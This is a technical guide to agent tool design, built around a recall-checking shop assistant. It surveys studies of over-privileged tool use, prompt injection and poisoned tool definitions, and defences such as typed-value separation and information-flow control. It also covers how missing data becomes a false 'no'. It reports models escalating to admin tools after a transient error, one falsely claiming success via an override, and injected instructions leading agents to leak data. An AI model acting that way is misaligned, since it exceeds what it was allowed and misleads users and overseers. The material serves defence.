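The main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate. It is the share of scenarios in which a model uses a higher-privilege tool within five turns, although it has not yet tried all the lower-privilege ones. Yang and colleagues tested eleven models. They report rates for each type of risk, and adding up the cases gives these overall figures:

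| Model | Over-privileged tool use rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% |

The two smallest models did worst, but even the very large Qwen3.5-397B chose a broader tool in a third of the scenarios. The rate also depended on the kind of privilege. Qwen3.5-397B used tools that bypassed a safety check in 45.7% of the relevant scenarios, but tools that affected more people or systems than necessary in only 13.1%.

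### What happens when the narrow tool fails

In ToolPrivBench, each lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a timeout, the first time the model calls it, but works if the model calls it again. The higher-privilege tools work immediately.

These errors account for most of GPT-5.2's mistakes. It chose a higher-privilege tool straight away in only 5 of the 544 scenarios. It did so in 13 more after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in another 35 after trying two. In one scenario that Yang and colleagues describe, a user asks the small model Qwen3-4B to enrol a student in a biology course. The normal enrolment tool returns an error saying that its service is momentarily unreachable and the call should be retried. The model instead calls `admin_force_entry_tool`, which ignores the enrolment rules, and tells the user that the enrolment succeeded "via administrative override".

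The rates in the table therefore describe models whose narrow tools always fail at first, which is much worse than normal conditions. The instructions also told models they could try other tools after a failure, but didn't mention privileges. A developer could easily add a warning about them. But real services fail, and an attacker may be able to cause the failure. If someone overloaded the service behind `check_recall`, the assistant might use `http_request` instead.

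### Do prompts and training help?

Ordinary safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, a method that teaches models to refuse harmful tasks. It greatly reduced harmful behaviour in two small models, but over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because enrolling a student is a harmless request, so a model trained to refuse harmful ones would not refuse it.

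The researchers also prompted models to prefer the lowest sufficient privileges and, after a failure, to retry or try another tool at the same level. This reduced over-privileged tool use, but less so once the lower-privilege tools began to fail.

Training models to choose lower-privilege tools worked better. The researchers first trained small Qwen models on examples of good choices, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score. A model earned 1 point for finishing with only lower-privilege tools and lost 1 point for using a higher-privilege tool too early. It could earn 0.3 points if it escalated after trying every lower-privilege tool. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, reached 18.9%. Scores on general tests changed little, although Qwen3-4B lost about three points on a test of tool selection.

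Some of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark. The training used different tasks, but the tools in training also failed on the first call and worked on the second, so the models could have learned that a retry always succeeds. Even if the gains carry over fully to real tools, a model that chooses the broader tool in 27% of such cases isn't a sufficient safeguard.

### Keeping a general tool behind approval

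A narrow tool protects little if the model can also call a general one. The figures above come from models that were not under attack. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave four models access to 122 sensitive tools on real MCP servers and added carefully written prompt injections. The attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time on average. The models had no additional defences, so a well-protected application should do better.

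The safest choice is to leave the general tool out, but a developer may have reason to keep one because no one can predict every question. For example, a customer might ask about a recall in Canada, whose register isn't on the shop's list. Writing a narrow tool for every such rare request would add definitions that the model almost never uses, making it harder for the model to choose the right tool for other requests.

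The shop could instead keep `http_request` and have an employee approve each call. The application must enforce the approval, since a hijacked model could ignore an instruction to ask first. With OpenAI's setting for restricting a model to certain tools, the shop can make `http_request` unavailable until an employee turns it on. The employee should see the exact address, headers and content before the request is sent. If staff keep approving requests to the Canadian register, the developers should add that register to `check_recall` so that approvals stay rare.

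A temporary failure shouldn't be a reason to ask for approval. The code behind `check_recall` can retry the register a few times before it returns an error, so that fewer errors reach the model and prompt it to try another tool.

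## Can restricting results to numbers and fixed options keep injected instructions out?

Narrow tools and approvals limit the damage a hijacked model can do. Developers can also make hijacking less likely by controlling which text reaches the model. Function calling lets outside text into the prompt through tool results and through any tool definitions that someone other than the developer wrote.

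### Poisoned tool definitions

A poisoned tool definition contains an instruction hidden by its author, for example in the description of the tool or one of its parameters. Applications usually load definitions before the user asks anything, so the instruction can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, connected agents to one MCP server with five ordinary tools and another with a poisoned tool. They combined 18 models, 12 frameworks (software that connects a model to its tools) and 45 attack scenarios. The injected instruction was in the poisoned tool's description in 26 scenarios, and the others used channels such as schema text and results.

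The attacks succeeded in 2,113 combinations, or 22.9% of those scored. In most of these successes, the model only called the attacker's tool. In about an eighth of them, a secret verifiably reached the researchers' server. The success rate depended mainly on the model, ranging from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Nine of the twelve frameworks had nearly the same rate, and none deliberately checked definitions for attacks. Scanning descriptions for suspicious patterns caught only 20 of the 45 scenarios and rejected 7.2% of harmless descriptions.

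A definition can also change after the developer has approved it. WebMCP lets a website offer tools to a visiting agent. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a malicious third-party script that alters those tools during the visit. When the script added a tool described as a required step, three models called it and leaked data in 59% of runs on average. They still finished the user's task in 81% of runs, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

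The shop's own definition of `check_recall` avoids both problems, but the shop can't write the results in advance.

### Instructions in tool results

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying software, with instructions hidden in file names, file contents, settings and terminal output. Over 26,220 runs without defences, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time according to a language model that judged the records, and 15.4% according to automatic checks. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The agents' only tool could run any shell command, so the figures don't predict how often a shop assistant with narrow tools would fail.

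A model can resist instructions injected in one place, such as tool results, and still follow them in the other, tool descriptions. In the MCP tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 followed 48.9% of the instructions in tool descriptions but only 0.3% of those in results disguised as coming from the user. GPT-4o-mini followed 2.6% of those in descriptions and 91.8% of those in the disguised results.

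How an application labels text may also matter. In *LivePI* (2026), injected instructions in group-chat messages succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. The software passed the chat messages to the model as if the user had written them, but labeled tool outputs as such.

Developers can tell the model to distrust outside text, but some attacks still succeed, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. Nguyen and colleagues used stricter instructions to reduce the success rate of a set of particularly successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports a smaller effect from marking untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The attack success rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and hardly changed for Kimi K2.5.

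### Two models instead of one

The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. That privileged model has the tools, while a separate quarantined model without tools reads the text.

Suppose a customer asks what other buyers think of the KT-204. The privileged model requests the reviews, and the software stores them under a name such as `reviews_1` and shows the model only that name. The privileged model then asks for a summary of `reviews_1`, which the quarantined model writes and the software stores as `summary_1`. The privileged model has the application show `summary_1` to the customer. An instruction hidden in a review could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the assistant issue a refund.

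The pattern is limited when the next action depends on what the text says. If the shop wants the assistant to open a safety case whenever a review reports a fire, the privileged model can't determine when to open one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds that the pattern can't handle tasks whose steps are set out in the untrusted text. An example is carrying out the return procedure on a manufacturer's web page.

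### Letting only typed values cross

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax the pattern just enough to allow such decisions. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer writes a schema for the information that may cross from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Each value must be an integer, a floating-point number, a boolean (true or false) or one option from an enum that the developer has vetted.
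2. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the schema.
3. Structured outputs, which use the constrained decoding described earlier, keep the answer within the schema.
4. The privileged model reads the values and chooses the next action.

For the safety case, one boolean field, `fire_reported`, would be enough. The quarantined model may return several fields or an array, but the developer keeps arrays short. Free text can still be passed in a stored variable that the privileged model can't read. The privileged model can pass information freely to the quarantined model, which can't act on it.

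An enum can keep injected instructions out only if someone trustworthy writes its options, because an option could itself be an instruction. The same is true of the list of links in the attack on Claude.

### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents in two versions each, one ordinary and one with typed values. Utility is the share of tasks completed without an attack:

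| Agent | Model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, typed | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent had to find and buy a product that matched a request in a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The researchers added an instruction to one review of the right product, telling the agent to leave the page. In the typed version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and, separately, on its relevance. The privileged model saw only the median scores and the number of reviews. Using typed values did not reduce task completion here, but even the ordinary agent completed only about a fifth of the tasks, so the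 test might have missed a small drop.

The calendar agent negotiated a meeting by email, and a hostile recipient asked it for the user's private appointments. The quarantined model turned each email thread into a list of suggested times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots. An enum is ideal for this task because the agent needs only a meeting time.

The typed calendar agent may still have a weakness that the test couldn't reveal. It copies a meeting description, which can come from the recipient's email, into the user's calendar without reading it. The privileged model can read the calendar, so an instruction in the stored description could reach that model if it arranged another meeting later.

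The bug-fixing test used 180 real bug reports, and the attack was an extra instruction at the end of a report. The quarantined model passed on one of 52 bug categories, one of three levels of difficulty, and a list of suspicious places in the code. For each place, it gave a file number, the first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as a region that probably contains the bug. Another model used these values to write three plans. A quarantined judge, which could see the original report, returned only the number of the best plan.

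This agent completed about a third fewer tasks than the ordinary one. A bug report explains what the user expected and what happened instead, and a list of 52 categories can't replace that explanation. Jacob and colleagues also needed a lot of testing to find a schema that worked, and other complicated tasks will probably take similar effort.

The researchers tested each agent with just one injected text. The security claim rests on the design, and the tests only check that the software follows it. One text would be weak evidence for a detector, because a different wording might get past it.

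The design still depends on correctly deciding what to trust. The bug-fixing software turns each file number back into a file path, and the privileged model also reads the code. Jacob and colleagues trust the code repository, but Nguyen and colleagues hid instructions in file names and file contents. A project that accepts code from strangers would need to check that code before running the agent.

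### How much can several fields carry together?

Typed values keep instructions out only if an attacker can't encode one in them. As calculated earlier for outgoing arguments, a field with N options carries at most log₂ N bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) gives a similar limit of log₂(N + 1) bits for a message from a fixed set, which allows for one extra outcome. By this formula, the field `recalled`, which has three possible values, carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

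The bug-fixing schema can carry far more. The category and the difficulty have 52 × 3 = 156 combinations, or about 7.3 bits. Suppose the project has 4,096 files of up to 2,048 lines. Each suspicious place then carries

12 bits (file) + 3 bits (role) + 11 bits (first line) + 11 bits (last line) = 37 bits.

Ten places hold about 377 bits in total, enough for 47 characters of ordinary text. A short command would fit, but the privileged model would have to read line numbers as letters, and nothing would prompt it to do that. Jacob and colleagues limit array length to prevent such decoding attacks, but they don't give the limit.

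Numbers without a limit leave a larger gap, because a 500-digit integer can carry about 1,660 bits, or 207 characters. So a field for a score from 0 to 10 needs an enforced range. Anthropic's strict mode doesn't enforce numerical limits, so a developer using it could list the eleven scores in an enum or have the application reject any other number.

### Microsoft's FIDES

Information-flow control applies such rules systematically. The software attaches labels to each piece of data, carries them along as the data moves, and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft agent that works this way. Its labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it. A summary of a trusted email and an untrusted one counts as untrusted.

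FIDES hides untrusted results in variables, as in the dual-model pattern. If the privileged model reads one of these variables, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software can block consequential actions such as sending money. Costa and colleagues relax this rule by adding the data's type to its label. They rank a boolean below an enum and an enum below a string, because a string can carry unlimited information. The developer can then let the agent act on an untrusted boolean but not on an untrusted string.

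In their example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers true or false to whether one does, and the privileged model reads the answer. If it is true, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which the privileged model passes to the calendar tool without reading the contents.

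Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack tasks in four simulated settings. An ordinary agent allowed 152 successful attacks. FIDES allowed 21 when it only hid data, and none when it also enforced its rules.

The rules made the agents less useful. If each setting counts equally, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, partly because o1 handled the variables better.

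These results don't show whether booleans and enums are safer. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the tested version because few AgentDojo tasks seemed to need it, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the evaluation never used the exception for small types. The case studies by Jacob and colleagues are therefore better evidence for typed values, although they cover fewer situations.

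FIDES also doesn't track what an agent reveals through its choices. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes an agent that reads a quarantined answer, then sends 1 or 0 depending on that answer. Neither number came from the untrusted text, so neither has an untrusted label.

### A valid value can be false

The number of bits an attacker can send doesn't measure the harm they can do. A single wrong bit, such as `recalled` being false when it should be true, may lead a customer to keep using a dangerous kettle.

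Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model, but acknowledge that an attacker could use them to make the agent less useful. A hostile review can include an instruction for the quarantined model to give it a score of 10, and the privileged model will receive a valid integer. A fake review with no injected instruction might get the same score.

Using the median limits the damage in the shopping test. If four honest reviews score 3, 4, 4 and 5 and a hostile one scores 10, the mean rises from 4 to 5.2, but the median stays at 4. A seller who wrote three of the five reviews could still move the median to 10. The bug-fixing agent lacks this protection because it relies on a single report. If that report falsely described a working security check as a bug, the agent might remove the check.

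Models resist injected instructions to break the output format much better than instructions to insert false information. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models produce structured documents, such as product records and hazard summaries, from source files, with injected instructions either in the source or at the end of the prompt. A Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives its version as both 4.6 and 5) broke the required format in 1% of the relevant trials but inserted false information in 45%. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, broke the format in 46% and inserted false information in 100%. The researchers suggest that a request to correct a fact looks more like normal use than a request to ignore instructions.

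Even a single boolean can mislead a model. MCP tools can have a `readOnlyHint` field, which indicates whether the tool only reads data. In a follow-up test, Lee and colleagues set it to true for a malicious tool and left the description neutral. The attack then succeeded in 60% of runs with GPT-5.4 and in every run with the other two models, compared with none when the hint was absent. Success rates for poisoned descriptions were much higher in this test than in the main experiment, so the exact figures may depend on the setup.

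To catch false values, the application has to compare them with something the attacker can't influence. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) warns against just asking a second model whether a value looks right, because the value may contain text written to persuade that model. Its system compares values with the user's request, with information the planning model had before it began, or with a short list of options the planner wrote. An attacker can make such a check fail but can't get a value of their choosing past it.

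If a register provides recall data in a fixed format, ordinary code can read it, and the shop doesn't need a quarantined model. If a register publishes only written notices, a quarantined model could extract the product number and fill in `recalled`. The shop's code could compare that product number with the one the customer asked about. This would catch a notice about the wrong kettle, but not a false value of `recalled` for the right one. Watson and colleagues recommend checking against several sources, so the shop could also consult the manufacturer's recall list. If the two disagree, the assistant shouldn't tell the customer that the kettle is safe.

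## How can a tool say that it does not know?

Checking the UK register against the manufacturer's list helps only if the shop can tell a negative answer from no answer at all. When a lookup turns up no recall for the KT-204, any of these may have happened:

- The code searched the register, and the register has no entry for the kettle.
- The register was unreachable.
- The register doesn't cover kettles.
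- The register refused access, perhaps because the shop's key had expired.
- The code searched a copy of the register that is out of date.

JSON has several ways to express absence, and each fits only some of these cases:

| What the tool returns | What it can express | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| `{"recalled": false}` | A completed search found no entry | Nothing, if the code uses it only for that |
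| `{"recalled": null}` | There is no answer | Which of the other four cases applies |
| `{"notices": []}` | The search matched nothing | Whether it could have matched anything |
| `{}` | Nothing about the kettle | Whether the code omitted the field on purpose or lost it |
| An error | The call failed, and possibly why | Nothing, but it fits only an unreachable register or refused access |

An error does not suit the two remaining cases, because the call worked. A register that covers only food can correctly return an empty list when queried about a kettle, but that list does not show whether the kettle is under recall.

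### When does a missing entry mean "no"?

Recall registers list only products that are under recall, so the shop's code returns `false` because it found no entry, not because an entry says the product is safe from recall. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called the assumption behind this the closed-world assumption, under which anything that doesn't follow from the database counts as false. For example, if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, the flight is taken not to connect them. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the question open.

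Reiter's example has four teachers (a, b, c and d), three students (A, B and C) and four entries: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who doesn't teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the query returns no names, because nothing in the database rules out that c or d teaches B. To give the same answers as under the closed-world assumption, the database would also need eight negative facts, such as "d does not teach B". The shop has 50,000 products and three registers, so its database would need almost 150,000 negative facts.

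The closed-world assumption saves that work, but Reiter points out that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain". He thought most applications met this condition. Queries in SQL, the standard database language, rely on the same assumption, as Imieliński (1999), in a review of *On Closed World Data Bases*, notes. An airline does know all its own flights, and the operator of a recall register should know all the recalls it has published. But the shop sees the register only through its own lookup, so its code should return `false` only if:

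1. the search finished, including every page of results;
2. the register covers this type of product and the relevant period;
3. the data is recent enough; and
4. the register understood the request, which the shop can check with the known-recall test described earlier.

If any of these conditions fails, the result should be null. But `true` requires only one matching notice, so the code can still return `true` if the connection drops after it has found the kettle on the first page.

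Even a well-founded `false` covers only recalls. The kettle could have a defect that nobody has reported yet, so the assistant can say that the register lists no recall, but not that the kettle is safe.

Reiter also showed that the closed-world assumption can contradict the data. Suppose the authority issues a notice that either the KT-204 or the KT-240 is under recall, but does not yet know which. Neither recall follows from the notice alone, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the notice. Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent Horn database, whose statements never take this either-or form. A plain list of recalled product numbers is a Horn database, but a notice written in ordinary language may not be.

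### Unknown and inapplicable

Edgar Codd invented the relational model, which organises data into tables and underlies most business databases. In *The Relational Model for Database Management*, Codd (1990) separates two kinds of missing value. If a supplier sells a part but nobody has entered its price, the price is missing but applicable. If an employee isn't married, the spouse's name is missing and inapplicable. Codd had previously used a single null, but here gives each kind its own mark. Neither mark is a value, so adding 5 to an unknown number gives an unknown number, not 5.

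Someone can fill in an unknown price as soon as it arrives, but Codd requires special permission to replace a mark showing that a value does not apply, because a sales commission for an employee who doesn't do any selling is probably an error. An assistant can use the same distinction to decide whether to retry a lookup. A lookup that failed because the register was offline may work in ten minutes, but retrying a recall lookup for a gift card won't help, because recalls don't apply to gift cards.

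A kettle may be under recall even if the register doesn't cover kettles, because another authority may keep the list for that type of product. Calling a recall inapplicable would be misleading, because the customer still doesn't know whether the kettle has been recalled.

Neither of Codd's marks helps when a whole row is missing. If nobody entered a recall, there is no row to mark, so the data looks the same as if the recall had never happened. The shop therefore needs the four conditions above as well as a null.

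Codd thought only these two kinds of missing value justified general support in database software. Most products offer a single null, and their manuals explain it differently. The PostgreSQL manual, in Crunchy Data's *Logical Operators*, explains it as "unknown", while MonetDB's *logical functions* explains it as "missing". Darwen (2012), in *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, objects that there is only one null but many reasons for something to be missing. That objection applies to `{"recalled": null}` too. A recall tool serves one purpose, so its developers can list the reasons that matter.

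### Combining the answers from three registers

Suppose a customer who has moved around Europe and America asks whether the kettle is under recall anywhere. If the EU and UK registers return `false` and the US register returns null, the answer depends on how the code combines the three results.

Three-valued logic extends the ordinary rules for true and false to null:

| a AND b | b is true | b is null | b is false |
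|---|---|---|---|
| **a is true** | true | null | false |
| **a is null** | null | null | false |
| **a is false** | false | false | false |

| a OR b | b is true | b is null | b is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a is true** | true | true | true |
| **a is null** | true | null | null |
| **a is false** | true | null | false |

| a | NOT a |
|---|---|
| true | false |
| false | true |
| null | null |

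The order of a and b makes no difference. To check an entry that involves null, replace the null with true and then with false. "True OR null" is true both times, so the missing value doesn't matter. "False OR null" is true one time and false the other, so the result is null. The tables also follow from arithmetic if true is 1, null is ½ and false is 0:

a AND b = min(a, b), a OR b = max(a, b), NOT a = 1 − a.

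"Recalled anywhere?" joins the registers with OR:

false OR false OR null = max(0, 0, ½) = ½, which is null.

The assistant should therefore say that the EU and UK registers show no recall and that it couldn't check the US one. If the EU register had returned `true`, the result would have been `true` even with the US register offline, and the assistant could have warned the customer at once.

Python's built-in function for this question gives a different answer:

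```python
answers = [False, False, None]   # EU, UK, US
any(answers)                     # False
```

Python writes null as `None`, and `any()` treats `None` as false. `not None` is `True`, so a line such as `safe = not recalled` would mark the kettle as safe while the register is offline. Adding up numbers is less dangerous, since `sum([1, 0, None])` stops with an error. The shop needs its own function:

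```python
def recalled_anywhere(answers):
    if any(a is True for a in answers):
        return True
    if not answers or any(a is None for a in answers):
        return None
    return False
```

The check for `not answers` covers an empty list. If a fault prevented the code from querying any register, `any([])` would also return `False`.

Codd later added a fourth truth value for inapplicable information. In his table, false OR unknown is unknown, but false OR inapplicable is false. The shop therefore shouldn't use "inapplicable" for a register that doesn't cover kettles, because combining it with two negative answers would give "no" rather than "unknown".

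Three-valued logic sometimes returns null when the answer is certain. The kettle is either under recall or not, yet "null OR NOT null" is null. Codd called such results "incorrect, but not traumatically incorrect". The notice about the KT-204 or the KT-240 causes the same problem. Each product's recall status is null, so "is at least one of them under recall?" also returns null, although the answer, according to the notice, is yes. Reiter (1983) blamed such difficulties on the underlying theory of databases, and argued that attempts to define truth tables with a third value typically fail.

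Imieliński and Lipski, in *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, require a system to be safe, meaning that it never leads to an incorrect conclusion, and complete, meaning that it reaches every valid one. The function above is safe as long as each register's answer is correct, but it isn't complete. Incompleteness is the less serious fault in a recall assistant, because an unnecessary "we couldn't find out" does less harm than a false "no".

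### How null and false disappear on the way to the model

Code can compute the right answer and still lose it when converting the result to JSON. A library usually does this conversion, called serialisation, and some libraries omit fields they treat as empty.

The programming language Go has an option for this named `omitempty`. According to the documentation of Go's original JSON package, the option leaves out a field whose value is false, 0, a nil pointer (Go's counterpart of null), or an empty string or list. In a thread on the issue tracker of Go (2015), a developer reported that this had broken a program that distinguished a missing boolean from a false one. Another participant answered that the option was working as intended. If `check_recall` used `omitempty` with an ordinary boolean, a completed search that found no recall would reach the model as `{}`.

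A newer JSON package for Go changes the option so that it leaves out only fields that would have become null, an empty string, an empty object or an empty list. A shop that switched to this package would keep its `false` results but still lose its nulls.

Losing a null is more dangerous, because the next program may turn the gap into `false`. According to GoLinuxCloud's *Golang json omitempty*, a tutorial, a field that is missing from the JSON keeps its zero value when Go reads it, and for a boolean that is false. An offline register could produce a negative answer in three steps:

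1. The register's code stores the unknown answer as a nil pointer, and `omitempty` leaves the field out, so it sends `{}`.
2. The shop's code reads this into an ordinary boolean, which stays false.
3. The shop's code sends the model `{"recalled": false}`.

No line of code sets the answer to false. Protocol Buffers, a compact data format from Google, carries a similar risk. In its widely used third version, an unset boolean reads as false, and the receiver can't tell it from one deliberately set to false unless the developer declared the field `optional`.

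The same thing happens with numbers. In an example from *Golang Omitempty Explained*, a program that doesn't know a dog's weight outputs 0, because an ordinary number or boolean type has no spare value for "unknown". In Go, developers can use a pointer to a boolean without `omitempty`, which produces true, false or null. They should also test the whole path by disconnecting the register and reading the exact text that the model receives.

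### A result schema for `check_recall`

The result needs enough fields to tell all five cases apart, and it should survive a library that drops nulls. This schema does both:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "status": {"enum": ["answered", "no_answer"]},
    "recalled": {"type": ["boolean", "null"]},
    "reason": {"enum": ["unreachable", "not_covered",
                        "access_refused", "out_of_date", null]},
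    "coverage": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "register": {"enum": ["EU", "UK", "US"]},
        "from": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"},
        "to": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"}
      },
      "required": ["register", "from", "to"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    "checked_at": {"type": "string", "format": "date-time"}
  },
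  "required": ["status", "recalled", "reason", "coverage", "checked_at"],
  "additionalProperties": false,
  "oneOf": [
    {"properties": {"status": {"const": "answered"},
                    "recalled": {"type": "boolean"},
                    "reason": {"const": null}}},
    {"properties": {"status": {"const": "no_answer"},
                    "recalled": {"const": null},
                    "reason": {"type": "string"}}}
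  ]
}
```

`status` repeats what a null in `recalled` already means. The repetition is deliberate, because "no_answer" is an ordinary string and `omitempty` won't remove it.

`recalled` holds the answer. The code may set it to `false` only if the four conditions above are met.

The `reason` field separates cases that null lumps together but that need different responses. The code can retry an unreachable register, but staff have to renew an expired key, and a customer whose product isn't covered needs to look elsewhere.

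`coverage` gives the register the code searched and the period for which its data is complete. If the UK data starts in 2015, a search can't rule out a 2012 recall, which matters for a second-hand kettle.

`checked_at` records when the lookup ran. The end date in `coverage` is still needed, because a lookup from this morning may have used a copy from three weeks ago. The shop has to decide how old a copy may be. If a copy older than that lists the kettle, the code should still return `true`, and the dates let the assistant add that the notice may have changed since.

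The `oneOf` part allows only consistent combinations, so a result with "no_answer" and `false` fails validation:

| What happened | `status` | `recalled` | `reason` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The register lists the kettle | answered | true | null |
| A completed search found no entry | answered | false | null |
| The register was offline | no_answer | null | unreachable |
| The register doesn't cover kettles | no_answer | null | not_covered |
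| The shop's key had expired | no_answer | null | access_refused |
| An old copy has no entry | no_answer | null | out_of_date |

Every field is required, so a validator also rejects a result if a library has dropped `recalled` from it. A nullable argument works the same way in the other direction, as described earlier. No field is meant for free text, which keeps injected instructions out. The two date formats need extra care because many validators ignore `format` unless a developer turns the check on.

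The difference between a null and a missing field matters even more when a model fills in the result, as the quarantined model would for a register that publishes only written notices. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models turn PDF documents into JSON. It compares each field with an answer written by a person, and distinguishes between a value, an explicit null and a missing field. It counts an omission when the document contains a value but the model leaves the field out, and a hallucination when the correct answer is null but the model supplies a value. It separates these errors because an omission loses true information, while a hallucination may add false information.

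It is just as important for the recall assistant to avoid a third combination, in which the notice states that the kettle is under recall but the model writes null. This mistake looks the same as a correct "unknown", so the shop should test for it separately. The shop should also keep the schema small, because none of the models that Ferguson and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced valid output for a schema with 369 fields.

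### Results and errors in MCP

According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification dated July 28, 2026, an MCP tool definition may include a result schema, called `outputSchema`. A server that provides one must return structured results that fit it, in a field named `structuredContent`, and the application should validate them. The server's code writes the result, so constrained decoding does not apply. If the application skips the validation, a mistake goes unnoticed.

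The Model Context Protocol previously required `structuredContent` to be an object. The current specification allows any JSON value, following a proposal from the project. A server may now return a bare null if its schema permits one, but that would leave out why there is no result, what was checked and when.

The server should also return the same JSON as text, for compatibility with older applications. In the specification's example of a user list, the text is instead a summary that begins "Found 2 users" and gives their names. Such summaries can contradict the data. If a recall server wrote "No recall found" next to a null, an application that passed on only the text would give the model a negative answer.

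MCP reports failures in two ways. A tool execution error is a normal result with the flag `isError` set to true, and it covers failures such as an unavailable service or an invalid argument. A protocol error means the request was faulty, for example because it named a tool that doesn't exist. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for TypeScript developers, says that a protocol error never reaches the model. The specification allows applications to pass protocol errors to the model, but recommends doing so only for tool execution errors. An offline register should therefore produce a tool execution error.

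Invalid arguments used to be harder to classify. A Model Context Protocol proposal classified them all as tool execution errors, so a message such as "register must be EU, UK or US" should now be returned where the model can read it and correct the call.

A failed call can also return structured data. Apollo GraphQL's *error handling*, the documentation for that company's MCP server, shows a result with both `isError: true` and `structuredContent`. The shop's server could do the same when the register is unreachable or a key has expired, and give the reason in the result. If the register doesn't cover a product, or the copy is out of date, `isError` should be false, because the call worked and repeating it won't help.

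Three other signals look like success without showing that the search succeeded:

- Apollo's server returns HTTP status 200 even when a tool fails.
- The specification's example of a failed call has `resultType` set to "complete". This means only that the server has finished responding. The alternative, "input_required", lets a server ask for something it needs, such as the kettle's serial number.
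- `isError` is itself a boolean that may be missing. The Model Context Protocol library for C# declares it as true, false or null, and the specification's examples of successful structured results leave it out. Applications treat a missing flag as success, so a server that forgets to set it after a failure appears to have succeeded.

The last of these is a closed-world assumption about errors, meaning that a call is presumed to have succeeded unless an error is reported, so it's only as reliable as the server's error handling. Including `status` in the result gives the application a second sign of failure that doesn't depend on the flag.

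### OpenAI's free-form results

OpenAI lets developers choose the format of a tool's result, so if the register is offline, the code behind `check_recall` could return `{"recalled": null}`, "ERROR 503", "none" or an empty string. OpenAI's interface would accept any of these.

Python makes it especially easy to turn a missing result into a misleading answer. If a lookup returns `None` and the developer converts it with `str()`, the model receives the word "None", which reads like "no recalls" when a customer has asked which recalls apply to the kettle. `json.dumps()` would have produced `null`, which is clearer, and the full result object would have been clearer still.

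Developers can use the schema above with OpenAI's models if their own code validates each result before sending it. The model doesn't see that schema, so the tool's description has to explain it. OpenAI advises developers to say there what the output represents. For `check_recall`, the description could read: "recalled is false only if a complete, current search of this register found no entry. If status is no_answer, it is unknown whether the product is under recall. Tell the customer so, and give the reason." An MCP server should include the same explanation, because an application may use the output schema for validation without showing it to the model.

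## Do models mistake missing data for a negative answer, and what prevents it?

A well-designed result helps only if the model reports it correctly. Suppose the UK register is offline and a customer asks whether the KT-204 is under recall. The assistant could answer in several ways:

| Answer | Kind |
|---|---|
| "I couldn't reach the UK register, so I don't know whether the kettle is under recall." | Honest report of the failure |
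| "The UK register shows no recall for this kettle." | False negative |
| "Yes, the maker recalled it in March because the lid can come loose." | Fabrication |
| "I'm not allowed to look up recalls." | False explanation |

For a product recall, a false negative is usually the most dangerous of these errors, because the customer may go on using a faulty kettle. An invented recall might only lead to a needless return. With a bank balance, an invented figure could do more harm.

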